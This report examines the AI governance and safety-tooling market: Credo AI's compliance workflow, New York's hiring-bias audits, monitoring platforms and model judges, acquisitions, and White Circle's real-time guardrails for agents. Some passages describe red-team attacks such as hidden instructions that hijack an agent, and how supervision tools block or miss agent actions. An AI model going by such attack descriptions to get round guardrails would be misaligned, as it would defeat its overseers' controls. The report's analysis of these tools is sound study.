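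Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by using insurance only for the first part of the damage. Operators carry $500 million of private insurance for each site and share the cost of a further pool of about $16 billion, and Congress decides what happens beyond that. A similar scheme could pay victims of a serious AI accident, but money would be of little use after an irreversible loss of control over AI.

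Even where someone could pay for the damage, a cap on an insurer's payout weakens its incentive to prevent the worst cases. If an AI system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, removing that risk is worth $10 million a year to society but only $50,000 a year to an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million.

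## Credo AI and governance software

Credo AI, which Navrina Singh founded in 2020, sells governance software to organisations that need to show that someone checked the AI they use. For example, a bank that buys a tool to rank job applicants might later have to show this to a regulator, a court or its own directors. Customers mostly get a well-organised record of their AI systems, with the risks and legal requirements of each. How much readers can learn about a model from the record depends on who tested the model and how.

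### One hiring tool's path through Credo AI

Suppose a manager at a bank wants to use a tool that scores applicants for jobs in New York. In the process described in Credo AI's *Getting Started*, she registers the tool and fills in a questionnaire about it. Her answers can trigger automatic actions, according to Credo AI's customer glossary. One answer might raise the tool's risk category, and another might apply a "policy pack", a set of requirements drawn from a particular law or standard.

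The risk category depends on where, how and why the bank will use the tool. That is a sensible way to decide how closely to examine it, since a hiring tool deserves more attention than one that books meeting rooms. But a fair hiring tool and a badly biased one would get the same category, because nobody has examined either yet.

Reviewers then agree on a plan that lists the risks the bank must reduce and the rules it must meet. They can sign off, request changes or reject the plan. The most common result is "approve with plan", according to Credo AI's *Reviews Documentation*, and a review can end in approval while change requests are still open. Approval may therefore mean only that people have agreed on what to do.

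Next, the manager and her colleagues supply evidence that the tool meets each requirement. Credo AI accepts typed statements, uploaded documents, images and numerical test results. Reviewers assess the evidence, and the software logs each decision, which gives the bank what Credo AI's *Create Artifacts for Audit* calls a "paper trail".

| Step | What goes into the record | Does anyone test the model? |
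|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The manager's description of the tool | No |
| Risk classification | A category that follows from her answers | No |
| Legal mapping | Requirements from laws, standards and company policy | No |
| Evidence | Statements, documents and test results | Sometimes, and usually the customer or its supplier does it |
| Approval | Reviewers' comments and decisions | No, they read the evidence |
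| Audit record | A log of changes and sign-offs | No |

Credo AI's *Control Library* lists about 50 controls, which are requirements that a customer can apply to a system. About half require someone to document something, such as the model's limitations or its training data. Only about five require a test or scan, such as one for harmful bias or poor performance. A description of the training data might still reveal that a hiring tool learned from ten years of decisions that favoured men, but only if a reviewer reads it and recognises the problem.

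### Who runs the tests

Credo AI offers an open-source testing tool called Lens. It turns a customer's requirements into tests of models and data, then sends the results to Credo AI's main platform, according to the OECD's *Credo AI Lens*. *Local Law No. 144* (Doria, 2023), a Credo AI blog post, describes how AdeptID, which makes software for matching people to jobs, used Lens. AdeptID's data scientists ran the bias tests, and Credo AI's staff reviewed the report. A reviewer in that position can spot a missing calculation, but is less likely to notice that the customer tested the model on an unusually favourable set of applicants.

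Credo AI also connects to Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, a service for building AI applications. According to Credo AI's 2025 announcement, developers test there for problems such as bias and false statements, and the results go straight into the governance record. This makes it harder to lose a bad result or copy it wrongly, but the developers are still testing their own work.

A bank that buys its hiring tool may not be able to test it. Credo AI's *Evaluating Third Party AI/ML for Legal Risk & Regulatory Compliance* describes a large financial company that asked the suppliers of its hiring tools for evidence. The suppliers uploaded their own documents and test results, and the company's staff accepted or rejected them. The company found one tool that did not comply and acted immediately. The process can therefore change a decision, but the account comes from Credo AI, which does not identify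 the customer or the fault. The suppliers also had a reason to send only their most favorable results.

Credo AI's assistant, GAIA, reads a document such as a product brief, drafts answers to the governance questionnaire and suggests risks and controls. Staff can edit or reject each suggestion. This helps overworked teams like one described in *Announcing General Availability of Govern AI Assistant (GAIA)* (Aldana and Stewart, 2026), which quotes a customer survey in which a director said their team had approved six of more than 100 requests to use AI. But a product brief describes what a tool is supposed to do, so if a busy manager accepts the answers GAIA drafted from it, the completed questionnaire contains no evidence of how the tool behaves.

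Credo AI's marketing is somewhat ahead of its product. Its advertisement *Measurable Trust for Every AI System* offers round-the-clock monitoring of AI in use. But in May 2026 Aldana and Stewart described such monitoring as the company's next step, and in September Credo AI still labelled its Agent Governor a research preview. The same advertisement promises "10x faster compliance", and one customer quoted there gives a similar figure for the EU's AI Act. Faster compliance saves office work but doesn't necessarily make AI systems treat applicants more fairly.

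Credo AI's *Enterprise AI Governance Platform* argues that security checks whether attackers can compromise an AI system, monitoring checks whether it works, and only governance determines whether an organisation can trust it. But a bank can hardly decide whether to trust a hiring tool without knowing whether it works, so the governance record is only as good as the test results other people put into it.

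### IBM, OneTrust and Holistic AI

Credo AI's competitors came to governance from different businesses, and their products still reflect this.

| Vendor | Starting point | Ownership and funding | Gartner's category, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (watsonx.governance) | Managing models | Part of a listed company | Leader |
| OneTrust | Privacy compliance | Private, valued at $4.5 billion in a 2023 funding round | Visionary |
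| Holistic AI | Auditing algorithms | Private startup from London | Challenger |
| Credo AI | AI policy and compliance | Private startup that raised $12.8 million in 2022 and $21 million in 2024 | Visionary |

IBM's customers often build their own models, and watsonx.governance can track a model's versions and measurements from development into use. That suits a bank with its own data scientists. OneTrust became known for helping companies comply with privacy law, which, like AI governance, involves inventories, questionnaires and risk assessments. A privacy team that already uses OneTrust can add AI systems to a process it knows, although knowing which personal data a model uses doesn't show whether its scores are any good. Holistic AI began with audits, and its researchers have published criticism of the measures that New York requires auditors to use.

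Startups in this market may not stay independent. Collibra, a data-management company with more than 700 customers, bought the Munich startup trail ML in October 2026 for an undisclosed price. *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (Stan, 2026) reports that trail ML's software identifies which rules apply to a system, checks whether its controls work and blocks AI agent actions that break policy. Customers who expect to need their audit records in five years may want to check whether they can export them if the vendor is sold.

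Buyers often rely on analysts to compare these products. In June 2026, the research firm Gartner published its first "Magic Quadrant" for the market, which charts 13 vendors by their vision and their ability to execute it. *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), a companion report, covers the same vendors. According to OneTrust's description of the chart, IBM is clearly ahead on both measures and Credo AI is below OneTrust on ability to execute. Holistic AI was outside the top category but advertises the highest score for risk and compliance, 3.90 out of 5.

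Credo AI had done better with Forrester, a rival research firm, which named it a Leader in 2025. The two firms can reasonably value different things. But there are several rankings, with many sub-scores, so almost any vendor can find a result to advertise. Monitaur's *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader* combines awards from three firms in its title.

Analysts earn money from both software buyers and vendors. Gartner sells research subscriptions and advice to both, and vendors also pay to distribute its reports. IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* offers the full report in exchange for readers' contact details, which IBM's sales staff can use. Gartner says that vendors cannot buy a better position. The software company NetScout accused it in a 2014 lawsuit of favouring vendors that spent more, but lost after the Connecticut courts treated the rankings as protected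 opinion. The case therefore gave buyers little evidence about whether spending affects the rankings. The rankings compare software companies and do not measure whether a bank's hiring tool becomes fairer after the bank installs the software.

### The laws that create the market

The EU's AI Act is the largest potential source of demand for vendors. It treats AI used for hiring or credit decisions as high-risk. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the duties for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight. Governance software records much of this work.

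These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the EU published an amendment, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. It moved the date for hiring, credit and similar systems to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. A vendor that had told customers to buy before the summer of 2026 lost its best argument for sixteen months. Customers that had already bought the software got more time to use it, which they may have needed.

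Enforcement of other parts of the Act has begun, but Stan reports that the EU's unit for frontier models has only 36 people. She thinks automated compliance sells because "the duty is heavy and the checking is thin". The unit's size is less relevant to hiring tools, which national authorities will mostly supervise. But her point probably applies to hiring tools too, since a company that doubts anyone will inspect its model closely has good reason to buy the cheapest record that looks complete.

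In the United States, the rules vary by state. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and has prohibited uses that discriminate. California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. Its rules also let a court consider whether an employer tested for bias, so a good test can help the employer in a lawsuit. Colorado's legislature passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and then postponed it. Vendors benefit from these differences, because a customer operating in thirty states may prefer to pay someone else to follow the changes.

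Governance vendors also try to influence regulation. When New York City was preparing to apply its hiring law, Credo AI (2022) argued in a public comment that design decisions, changes to models and test results must be documented, and described its own platform for doing so. The advice was reasonable, but following it would also have increased demand for the platform.

Customers may want a certificate even where no law requires one. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. To get certified, a company has to show an outside auditor that it has an AI policy, gives named people responsibility, assesses risks, reviews its own work and corrects problems.

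The certificate covers the organisation's management and does not certify that any model is safe. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may be wrong or how unequally it may treat people. A bank could be certified even if its hiring tool turned away good female applicants, as long as the bank had a process for finding such problems and followed it. Anthropic obtained the certificate in January 2025, which is some evidence of orderly management but doesn't show whether Claude would deceive its testers. The insurance-backed certificates for AI agents, unlike this one, require attacks on the agent itself.

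### A worked bias audit

The compliance test in New York City's Local Law 144 measures bias in automated hiring tools. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a ban on using such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

Auditors have to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose the bank's tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men:

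Women's selection rate = 30/100 = 0.30

Men's selection rate = 50/100 = 0.50

Impact ratio = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60

The federal agencies that enforce American employment discrimination law have used 0.80 as a rule of thumb since 1978, so 0.60 is a warning. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 doesn't require the bank to act on it. The bank could publish the figure and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might sue under other discrimination laws.

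The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. A tool that picked 50 women and 50 men by lottery would score a perfect 1.00 without predicting anything about their performance. Suppose the bank hires the 30 women and 50 men its tool selected, and a year later 27 of the women but only 25 of the men are doing well. The tool seems to have set a higher bar for women. If instead 24 of the women and 40 of the men were doing well, or 80% of each group, the tool might have applied the same standard to both. The impact ratio is 0.60 in either case. The performance figures also leave out the people the bank rejected, some of whom would have been excellent.

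The ratio is also less reliable for small groups. If the tool selected three of ten women and five of ten men, the ratio would still be 0.60, but chance could easily explain the difference. With 100 people in each group at the same selection rates, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

Many tools give scores instead of a yes or no. For these, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who worked at Holistic AI, argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men might score above the median, giving a ratio of 1.00. But if the 20 highest scores all belonged to men and the bank interviewed only the top 20, no woman would get an interview.

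The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations of them, but it omits age and disability, which is a large gap. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American lawsuit over screening software, a federal judge in 2025 allowed older applicants to pursue age-discrimination claims together. An employer could have a flawless New York audit that gives it no information about that risk.

Auditors also have a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't settle whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. If the tool scores men and women equally but recruiters then ignore the women on its shortlist, only an audit of the whole process would catch it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software to automate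 these audits, also report running into problems with the reliability of the data and the choice of demographic groups.

### Did New York's paperwork change anything?

Employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such tools and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A company can conclude that it is exempt because its recruiters, rather than the software, make the decisions.

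This discretion also makes the published audits unrepresentative. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 loses little by publishing it, while one with 0.60 has a strong reason to decide that the law does not apply. The published audits alone therefore probably give too favourable a picture of hiring software.

The city's enforcement did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York's state comptroller audited it in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective". The comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's statement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said that the city had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers disclosed nothing. Applicants then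 often don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain, and the city has less reason to investigate.

Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). That is a small sum for a large employer unless violations add up. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Tougher enforcement would produce more audits, which are needed to judge fairly whether the audits help.

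All these studies count documents and possible breaches. To learn whether the law made hiring fairer, researchers would need to compare who got jobs before and after it took effect, and compare New York employers with similar employers elsewhere. The evidence so far shows that compliance was poor, but not whether the law works when employers follow it.

Surgical safety checklists are a better-studied form of paperwork. When eight hospitals around the world adopted one, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to a 2009 study. Ontario later required its hospitals to use such checklists, but a 2014 study of 101 hospitals there found no significant fall in deaths, although nearly all reported using them. The studies differed in many ways, and Ontario's death rate was low to begin with. A plausible explanation is that the first hospitals trained their teams to talk through each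 item, while some in Ontario mainly ticked boxes. A governance platform could likewise improve safety or have little effect, depending on whether teams use it to discuss risks or just fill in the forms.

### The case for keeping a list

Vendors reply that an organisation cannot manage systems it hasn't listed. According to Credo AI, the financial company that checked its hiring suppliers had started with "zero visibility" into its legal risks. Public auditors, who don't sell governance software, have found the same problem. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that in 2025 the New York comptroller examined four state agencies that used AI for purposes such as monitoring prisoners and detecting licence fraud, and found no inventory, limited training and inadequate safeguards.

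The reply is correct but incomplete. If a supplier announces that an update has made its model reject applicants with foreign degrees, a bank with a good inventory of its AI systems can find every affected one that afternoon. Without an inventory, the bank may spend weeks asking departments what they use while the tool keeps rejecting those applicants.

But someone has to put the systems on the list. A 2026 state audit criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Credo AI and some rivals sell software that searches for unlisted AI. It can probably detect employees' use of an outside chatbot more easily than a scoring feature that a supplier has quietly added to existing recruitment software.

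Petar Tsankov, who runs the competitor LatticeFlow AI, told CIO Influence that governance by checklist is not enough and that organisations need technical evidence. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because he sells technical evaluations, but the list of controls in Credo AI's own library supports him. A customer can fix much of this without changing vendors. The bank could set a rule that no hiring tool goes live until someone outside the hiring department has tested it on the bank's own past applicants, including some it rejected, and uploaded the results. Credo AI's software can record that requirement and show who waived it, but the bank has to impose it.

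## Arize, Fiddler and the model-monitoring platforms

The test results in a governance record often come from MLOps platforms, software that engineers use to test and monitor their models. Arize, Fiddler, Braintrust and Weights & Biases sell such software, mostly to people who want an AI product that works. The word "safety" is fairly new in this market, and cybersecurity companies that are buying the platforms have helped introduce it.

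### What the platforms measured before chatbots

Before ChatGPT, most models that businesses ran made narrow predictions, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan. Weights & Biases, founded in 2017, recorded how engineers trained each version of a model so they could see which settings worked best. Fiddler and Arize started soon afterwards and focused on models already in use. Their software logged each prediction with the data behind it and compared results between versions. It also checked for drift, which occurs when the cases a model receives come to differ from those it was trained on.

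Engineers often measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into bins, such as income bands, and compare each bin's expected share *e*, usually taken from the training data, with its actual share *a*:

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*)

If half of a lender's past applicants earned less than $50,000 a year, and 70% of this month's applicants do, the calculation is:

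Lower earners: (0.70 − 0.50) × ln(0.70/0.50) ≈ 0.067

Higher earners: (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30/0.50) ≈ 0.102

PSI ≈ 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

By the usual rule of thumb, a result under 0.1 means little change and one over 0.25 means a large change, so this is a moderate shift.

An engineer who gets this alert knows that the applicants have changed, perhaps because of a new advertisement, but not whether the model is making worse decisions. The model may be just as accurate for poorer applicants as for richer ones. The index also doesn't show the direction of the change, since it would still be 0.17 if the share of lower earners had fallen to 30%.

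Harm can also occur without any drift. If a large local employer is about to close, this month's applicants may look the same on paper as last year's, but far more of them will default. A model that was unfair to women from the start will still score zero on the drift index as long as the same mix of people keeps applying. Engineers still find the index useful because they can calculate it immediately, while a lender may wait a year or more to learn who defaulted.

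### Traces, test sets and model judges

Ordinary monitoring is bad at detecting errors in the text that language models produce. An airline's chatbot can answer in half a second, cause no software errors and still promise a refund that doesn't exist. NAND Research's *Dynatrace Acquires Arize* (2026) lists invented facts, answer quality and gradual changes in behaviour as problems that conventional monitoring doesn't cover. The platforms have added three main tools to deal with them.

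A trace is a record of each step an AI system took. For the airline, it might show that the chatbot read the customer's question correctly, searched the company's documents, found a refund policy from 2023 and summarised it accurately. The fault would then be in the search, and rewriting the chatbot's instructions would not have helped. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* lists 13 products that record traces of what agents do, ten of them at least partly open source.

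Traces can also be a risk, because they may contain everything customers typed. The October 2026 version of Phoenix, Arize's open-source tracing tool, requires a login if other machines can reach it and makes users change the default administrator password. Any company running an older copy should check that it has these protections.

Engineers can then add the failed conversation to a test set, a collection of examples that they run through every new version before release. The airline might build up 500 examples over a year. A test set protects well against repeated mistakes, but it contains only problems that somebody has noticed or imagined.

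Reading 500 answers after every small change is tedious, so a second language model usually scores them. The engineers give this judge instructions, such as "mark the answer wrong if it promises anything that the policy doesn't", or show it two answers and ask which is better. Much of what the platforms report about quality now depends on these judges.

### How well the judges agree with people

Language models used to grade AI answers agree with people fairly well on everyday questions. Zheng and colleagues, who popularised the method in 2023, found that GPT-4 chose the same answer as human graders 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

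Specialist questions are harder for model judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which model judges agreed with experts 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Choosing between two answers at random would give 50% agreement, so the judges were only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Those judges are now old, and current models may do better. But the November 2026 paper still treats its own judges' verdicts as a measure of consistency rather than accuracy.

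Errors of this size can hide a real improvement. Imagine that specialists would prefer a health chatbot's new version on 60 of 100 questions. A judge that agrees with them two thirds of the time, and errs equally in both directions, would prefer it on about 53:

60 × 2/3 + 40 × 1/3 ≈ 53

A clear improvement now looks almost like a tie. Judges also tend to favour an answer because of where it appears, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this position bias can reach 10 to 15 percentage points. If the old version always came first and gained 10 points from it, the new version would seem to lose, 43 to 57. The standard remedy is to run each comparison a second time with the order reversed and record a tie if the verdicts differ, which doubles the cost.

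Judges also rate longer answers higher, even when the extra text adds nothing. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that read images as well as text, found them even more vulnerable to length than to position. A team that picked every release by a judge's score might end up with a chatbot that gives needlessly long answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one developer's model may not work for another's.

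The most important bias when comparing developers is self-preference, an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own answers over other models' answers. A business that uses a GPT model to choose between GPT and Claude may therefore get a result skewed towards GPT. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels saying who wrote an answer can also bias judges.

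*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated its trials 50 times to see how much verdicts vary from run to run, and it supports checking judges against people separately for each task. A platform's dashboard can display a score of 94% even if nobody has done this check. A hospital could have two pharmacists grade 200 answers about medicines and compare their grades with the judge's. This would take a few days and would also show how often the pharmacists disagree with each other.

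### Observability, trust, quality and safety

| Company | Main word or phrase in its self-description | Function behind it | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arize | Observability | Traces, experiments and human feedback | Engineers can find out why an agent failed |
| Fiddler | Trust | Models that score prompts and answers and can block them | Fewer of the faults on a list reach users |
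| Braintrust | Quality | Test sets and scoring functions | The new version scores at least as well as the old one |
| Weights & Biases | Developer platform | Records of training, plus evaluation and monitoring | Engineers can compare and repeat experiments |

Arize makes modest claims that are easy to match to its product. Its *Agent Observability, Evaluation & Improvement Platform* offers to turn information from agents in use into improvements. When Arize announced its sale, it recalled that the founders' original slogan was "We Make the World's AI Work". Neither the slogan nor the platform description promises to protect anyone. Braintrust, founded in 2023, is similarly practical. Its documentation defines an evaluation as example data, a task to run on it and functions that score the results. Customers can use those functions to check for rude replies or leaked passwords, but they have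 to decide to do so.

Orrick, the law firm that represented Weights & Biases, describes it in *Weights & Biases to be Acquired by CoreWeave* (2025) as an AI developer platform for training models and for evaluating and monitoring applications. The description is accurate and does not mention safety.

Fiddler's marketing uses the words "responsible" and "trust", and both refer to real functions. Benhamou Global Ventures' *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C*, an investor's copy of the company's announcement, calls Fiddler an observability and security platform for "responsible AI". "Responsible" mostly refers to tools for reducing bias. Fiddler's "trust models" are small models that evaluate and filter text inside a customer's own systems. CBINEWS's *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026) reports that they block malicious prompts and harmful answers, and Fiddler says they add less than 80 milliseconds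 to a request. Customers also need to know a filter's error rate, which is harder to advertise than its speed.

Fiddler's buyer, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, introduced the word "safety". *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, as saying that "safety is the bigger opportunity" than keeping attackers out. He uses the word to mean letting AI run at full speed inside a business with a human in control. He also expects companies that can reliably stop their agents to use more of them. If he is right, total harm from agents could increase even as each agent becomes safer. For example, a company that halves the expected damage per agent but runs ten times as many agents has five times the total expected damage.

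### Who owns the platforms now

| Platform | Buyer | Buyer's main business | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases | CoreWeave | Renting out computing power for AI | Completed May 5, 2025 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Frontier models | Announced March 9, 2026 |
| Arize | Dynatrace | Monitoring ordinary software | Completed by October 2, 2026 |
| Fiddler | CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | Announced November 2, 2026; still pending in mid-November |

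Dynatrace agreed to pay $915 million for Arize (Dynatrace, 2026) and has completed the acquisition (Daws, 2026). CrowdStrike did not disclose what it will pay for Fiddler, but Otto cites a Wall Street Journal report of $400 million. The two prices total about $1.3 billion, nearly as much as all the funding that New Market Pitch counted for specialised AI safety companies, although buying a company outright is different from investing in one.

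Neither Dynatrace nor CrowdStrike makes a leading AI model, so they have no obvious reason to favour one developer's models. Dynatrace wants to connect an agent's behaviour with the servers and applications it runs on, which could help a customer whose chatbot fails because a database is slow. CoreWeave is slightly less neutral, because it earns more when customers train more models on its chips, and Weights & Biases helps them decide which experiments to run. Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* reports a commitment to let customers keep choosing their own models and infrastructure providers.

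OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises the harder problem, because many Fortune 500 companies presumably also use Promptfoo to test agents built on OpenAI's competitors' models. Promptfoo's software attacks AI applications before release to find their weaknesses, and it works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*, OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo. OpenAI (2026) also said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI "coworkers", once the deal was complete.

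An owner could bias such a tool without falsifying results, because someone has to choose which attacks the software runs by default. Suppose there are 100 attacks, and OpenAI's model and a rival's each fail 12 of them. If the staff drop four attacks that only OpenAI's model fails, its failure rate becomes 8 of 96, or 8.3%, while the rival's becomes 12 of 96, or 12.5%. The rival's failure rate is now 50% higher than OpenAI's, though both figures are correct. Even honest employees might let this happen by prioritizing the problems their new colleagues ask about.

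There is no evidence that OpenAI has done anything of the kind, and it would be easier to catch here than in tests of unreleased frontier models. Promptfoo's core is open source, so outsiders can see if an attack has been removed and add it back. A customer can also run a rival tool on the same agent and compare the failures. OpenAI's ownership might reduce harm overall if Frontier makes testing routine for businesses that would otherwise skip it.

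Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* expects some businesses that use several developers' models to prefer neutral alternatives anyway, and suggests Protect AI, SPLX and Noma Security. Neutrality has a narrow meaning in this market, since Protect AI and SPLX had already been sold in 2025 to the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Pulse 2.0's *Fiddler* reports that Fiddler advertised a "neutral" product when it raised $30 million in January 2026. Ten months later, Fiddler agreed to be sold. Buyers should therefore check that they can take their test sets and traces elsewhere, as they should with their records in governance software.

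### Which functions reduce a named harm

Promptfoo's attack tests have the best claim to be safety products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) lists the risks they address, including leaked data, hidden instructions that hijack an agent, and an agent's unsafe use of its tools. A retailer can count the results. If its agent reveals another customer's order in 9 of 200 attacks before a repair and 1 of 200 afterward, the retailer has reduced that harm, at least from similar attacks.

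Fiddler's filters can reduce named harms in a similar way. EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026) describes them as screening text for listed risks, so a customer should read the list and measure how often the filters miss something on it. Comparing a lending model's errors for men and women can also reduce a named harm, provided someone corrects the model when the errors differ.

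Drift alerts, training records and general helpfulness scores are ordinary quality control, and a vendor that calls them safety features uses the term too loosely. They improve products and may lead an engineer to a dangerous fault, but nobody can say beforehand which harm they are supposed to prevent.

Traces are harder to classify. Kurtz calls Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent", and the comparison is apt, perhaps in a way he didn't intend. Flight recorders made flying safer because investigators studied them after crashes and regulators could make airlines fix the problems found. A business that stores traces but never reads them gains only an archive of its customers' conversations.

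The importance of checking for false statements depends on how the AI is used. In a recipe app, the checks improve the product. In a pharmacy's chatbot, a false statement can lead to a tenfold overdose, and an overall accuracy score of 98% won't show whether the errors are about doses or opening hours. The pharmacy can use the same software to test 300 questions about doses alone, have a pharmacist check the software's grading, and refuse to release any version that makes a dangerous mistake.

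## White Circle and the startups that supervise AI agents

White Circle, a Paris startup, sells software that checks an AI agent's steps while it works and can stop them. Monitoring platforms mostly record and score what an AI system has already done, when an agent may already have sent a payment or deleted a database. White Circle's press release, *White Circle Raises $60 Million to Build Real-Time Supervision for AI Agents* (2026), calls the company an "AI safety research lab and control platform". Vero Security and Dante Security look for the agents that a company's staff already use, and Sequent tries to prove that code follows stated rules.

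### How a guardrail stops an action

Suppose a bank's AI customer-service agent decides to refund a customer $900. The bank's software holds the refund and sends the guardrail a description of it, often with the conversation that led to it. A classifier, usually a language model, checks the refund against the bank's policy. Speakeasy's *Guardrails*, the documentation for one such product, describes a judge model that returns a yes-or-no decision, a confidence score and a written reason for a human reviewer. The guardrail then allows the refund, blocks it or sends it to a manager to decide.

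The bank doesn't need AI to enforce a policy like "no refund above $500 without approval", because one line of ordinary code can compare two numbers. A classifier is useful for rules that take judgement, such as "don't give customers individual tax advice".

Blocking may also depend on the customer's own programmers. Datadog, an established software company, offers a guardrail that returns an action but blocks nothing by itself, according to its *HTTP API* documentation. If the bank's code doesn't wait for the answer, the refund goes out anyway.

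White Circle says its software can block, rewrite or flag whatever breaks a customer's policy. Customers can make the agent wait for every check, run the checks alongside the agent, or check only high-risk tasks. Checks that run alongside the agent don't slow it down, but they may finish too late to stop a payment.

White Circle's main technical claim is that it judges an agent's whole run as well as single messages (Dina, 2026, *White Circle raises $60M to supervise AI agents in real time*). This matters because ordinary steps, such as reading a customer list, compressing a file and sending an email, could together amount to data theft. The company estimates that watching an agent takes 100 to 400 times as many requests to its models per interaction as watching a chatbot did in 2023. It says its models must judge long runs in under 100 milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, 400 checks run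 one after another would delay an agent by 40 seconds.

### White Circle's money, customers and tests

White Circle raised $11 million in seed funding in May 2026 and announced another $60 million on December 8, at a valuation of $500 million. DST Global Partners led the second round. The company's customers include Lovable, which lets people build software by describing it, and businesses in finance, law and education. In May it had 20 staff and said it had processed more than a billion requests (Nolan, 2026, *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*).

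Denis Shilov, a co-founder and the chief executive of White Circle, argues that businesses need a check independent of the model's developer. He told Fortune that developers charge for the text a model processes even when it refuses a harmful request, so they have less reason to block abuse early. He also asked why anyone would trust Anthropic to judge its own model's output, a fair question and the main argument for third-party testers. But White Circle presumably earns more when customers check more steps, so it has a reason to recommend more checking. Its early backers also include senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, although they invested as individuals.

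White Circle has published two tests. For one, KillBench, it ran more than a million experiments in which 15 models had to choose which of two fictional people should die. The models' choices changed with details such as nationality, religion and phone brand, and the effect grew when the models had to answer in a fixed format that software can read. The research is useful to anyone who lets a model make decisions about people, but it tests other companies' models, not White Circle's filter. A filter that checks one decision at a time would also struggle to catch this kind of bias, because it is visible only across many decisions.

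The second test, *CircleGuardBench* (2025), does cover guardrails. It uses harmful questions in 17 categories, disguised versions of those questions, and harmless questions. White Circle combined accuracy and speed into one score, in which a flawless but very slow system gets at most 0.7. The score multiplies the accuracy measures together. With three measures, a fast system that scored 0.89 on each would get 0.89³, or about 0.705, and rank above the flawless one. That trade-off between accuracy and speed may suit a shopping chatbot, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a hospital's filter.

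White Circle reported that its own two models beat Google's ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on all the key measures. The company chose the questions, the scoring and the competitors, so this is weak evidence. Outsiders couldn't repeat the test by downloading the models, because White Circle had no public models on its Hugging Face page in June 2026. It has since released Halo, a tool for fine-tuning models, but Halo doesn't let anyone measure how often the company's filter is wrong.

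### An independent comparison

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) provides the best independent evidence, comparing 33 supervision systems from 17 developers. None of the researchers sells guardrails. The systems included specialised guardrails and general models that the researchers asked whether a message was harmful.

In the test of ordinary requests, 24 systems judged 1,100 harmful messages (100 in each of 11 categories) and 300 harmless ones. The researchers wrote some messages, took others from existing collections and generated the rest with a model. They ran the test five times and measured speed separately.

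| System | Kind | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
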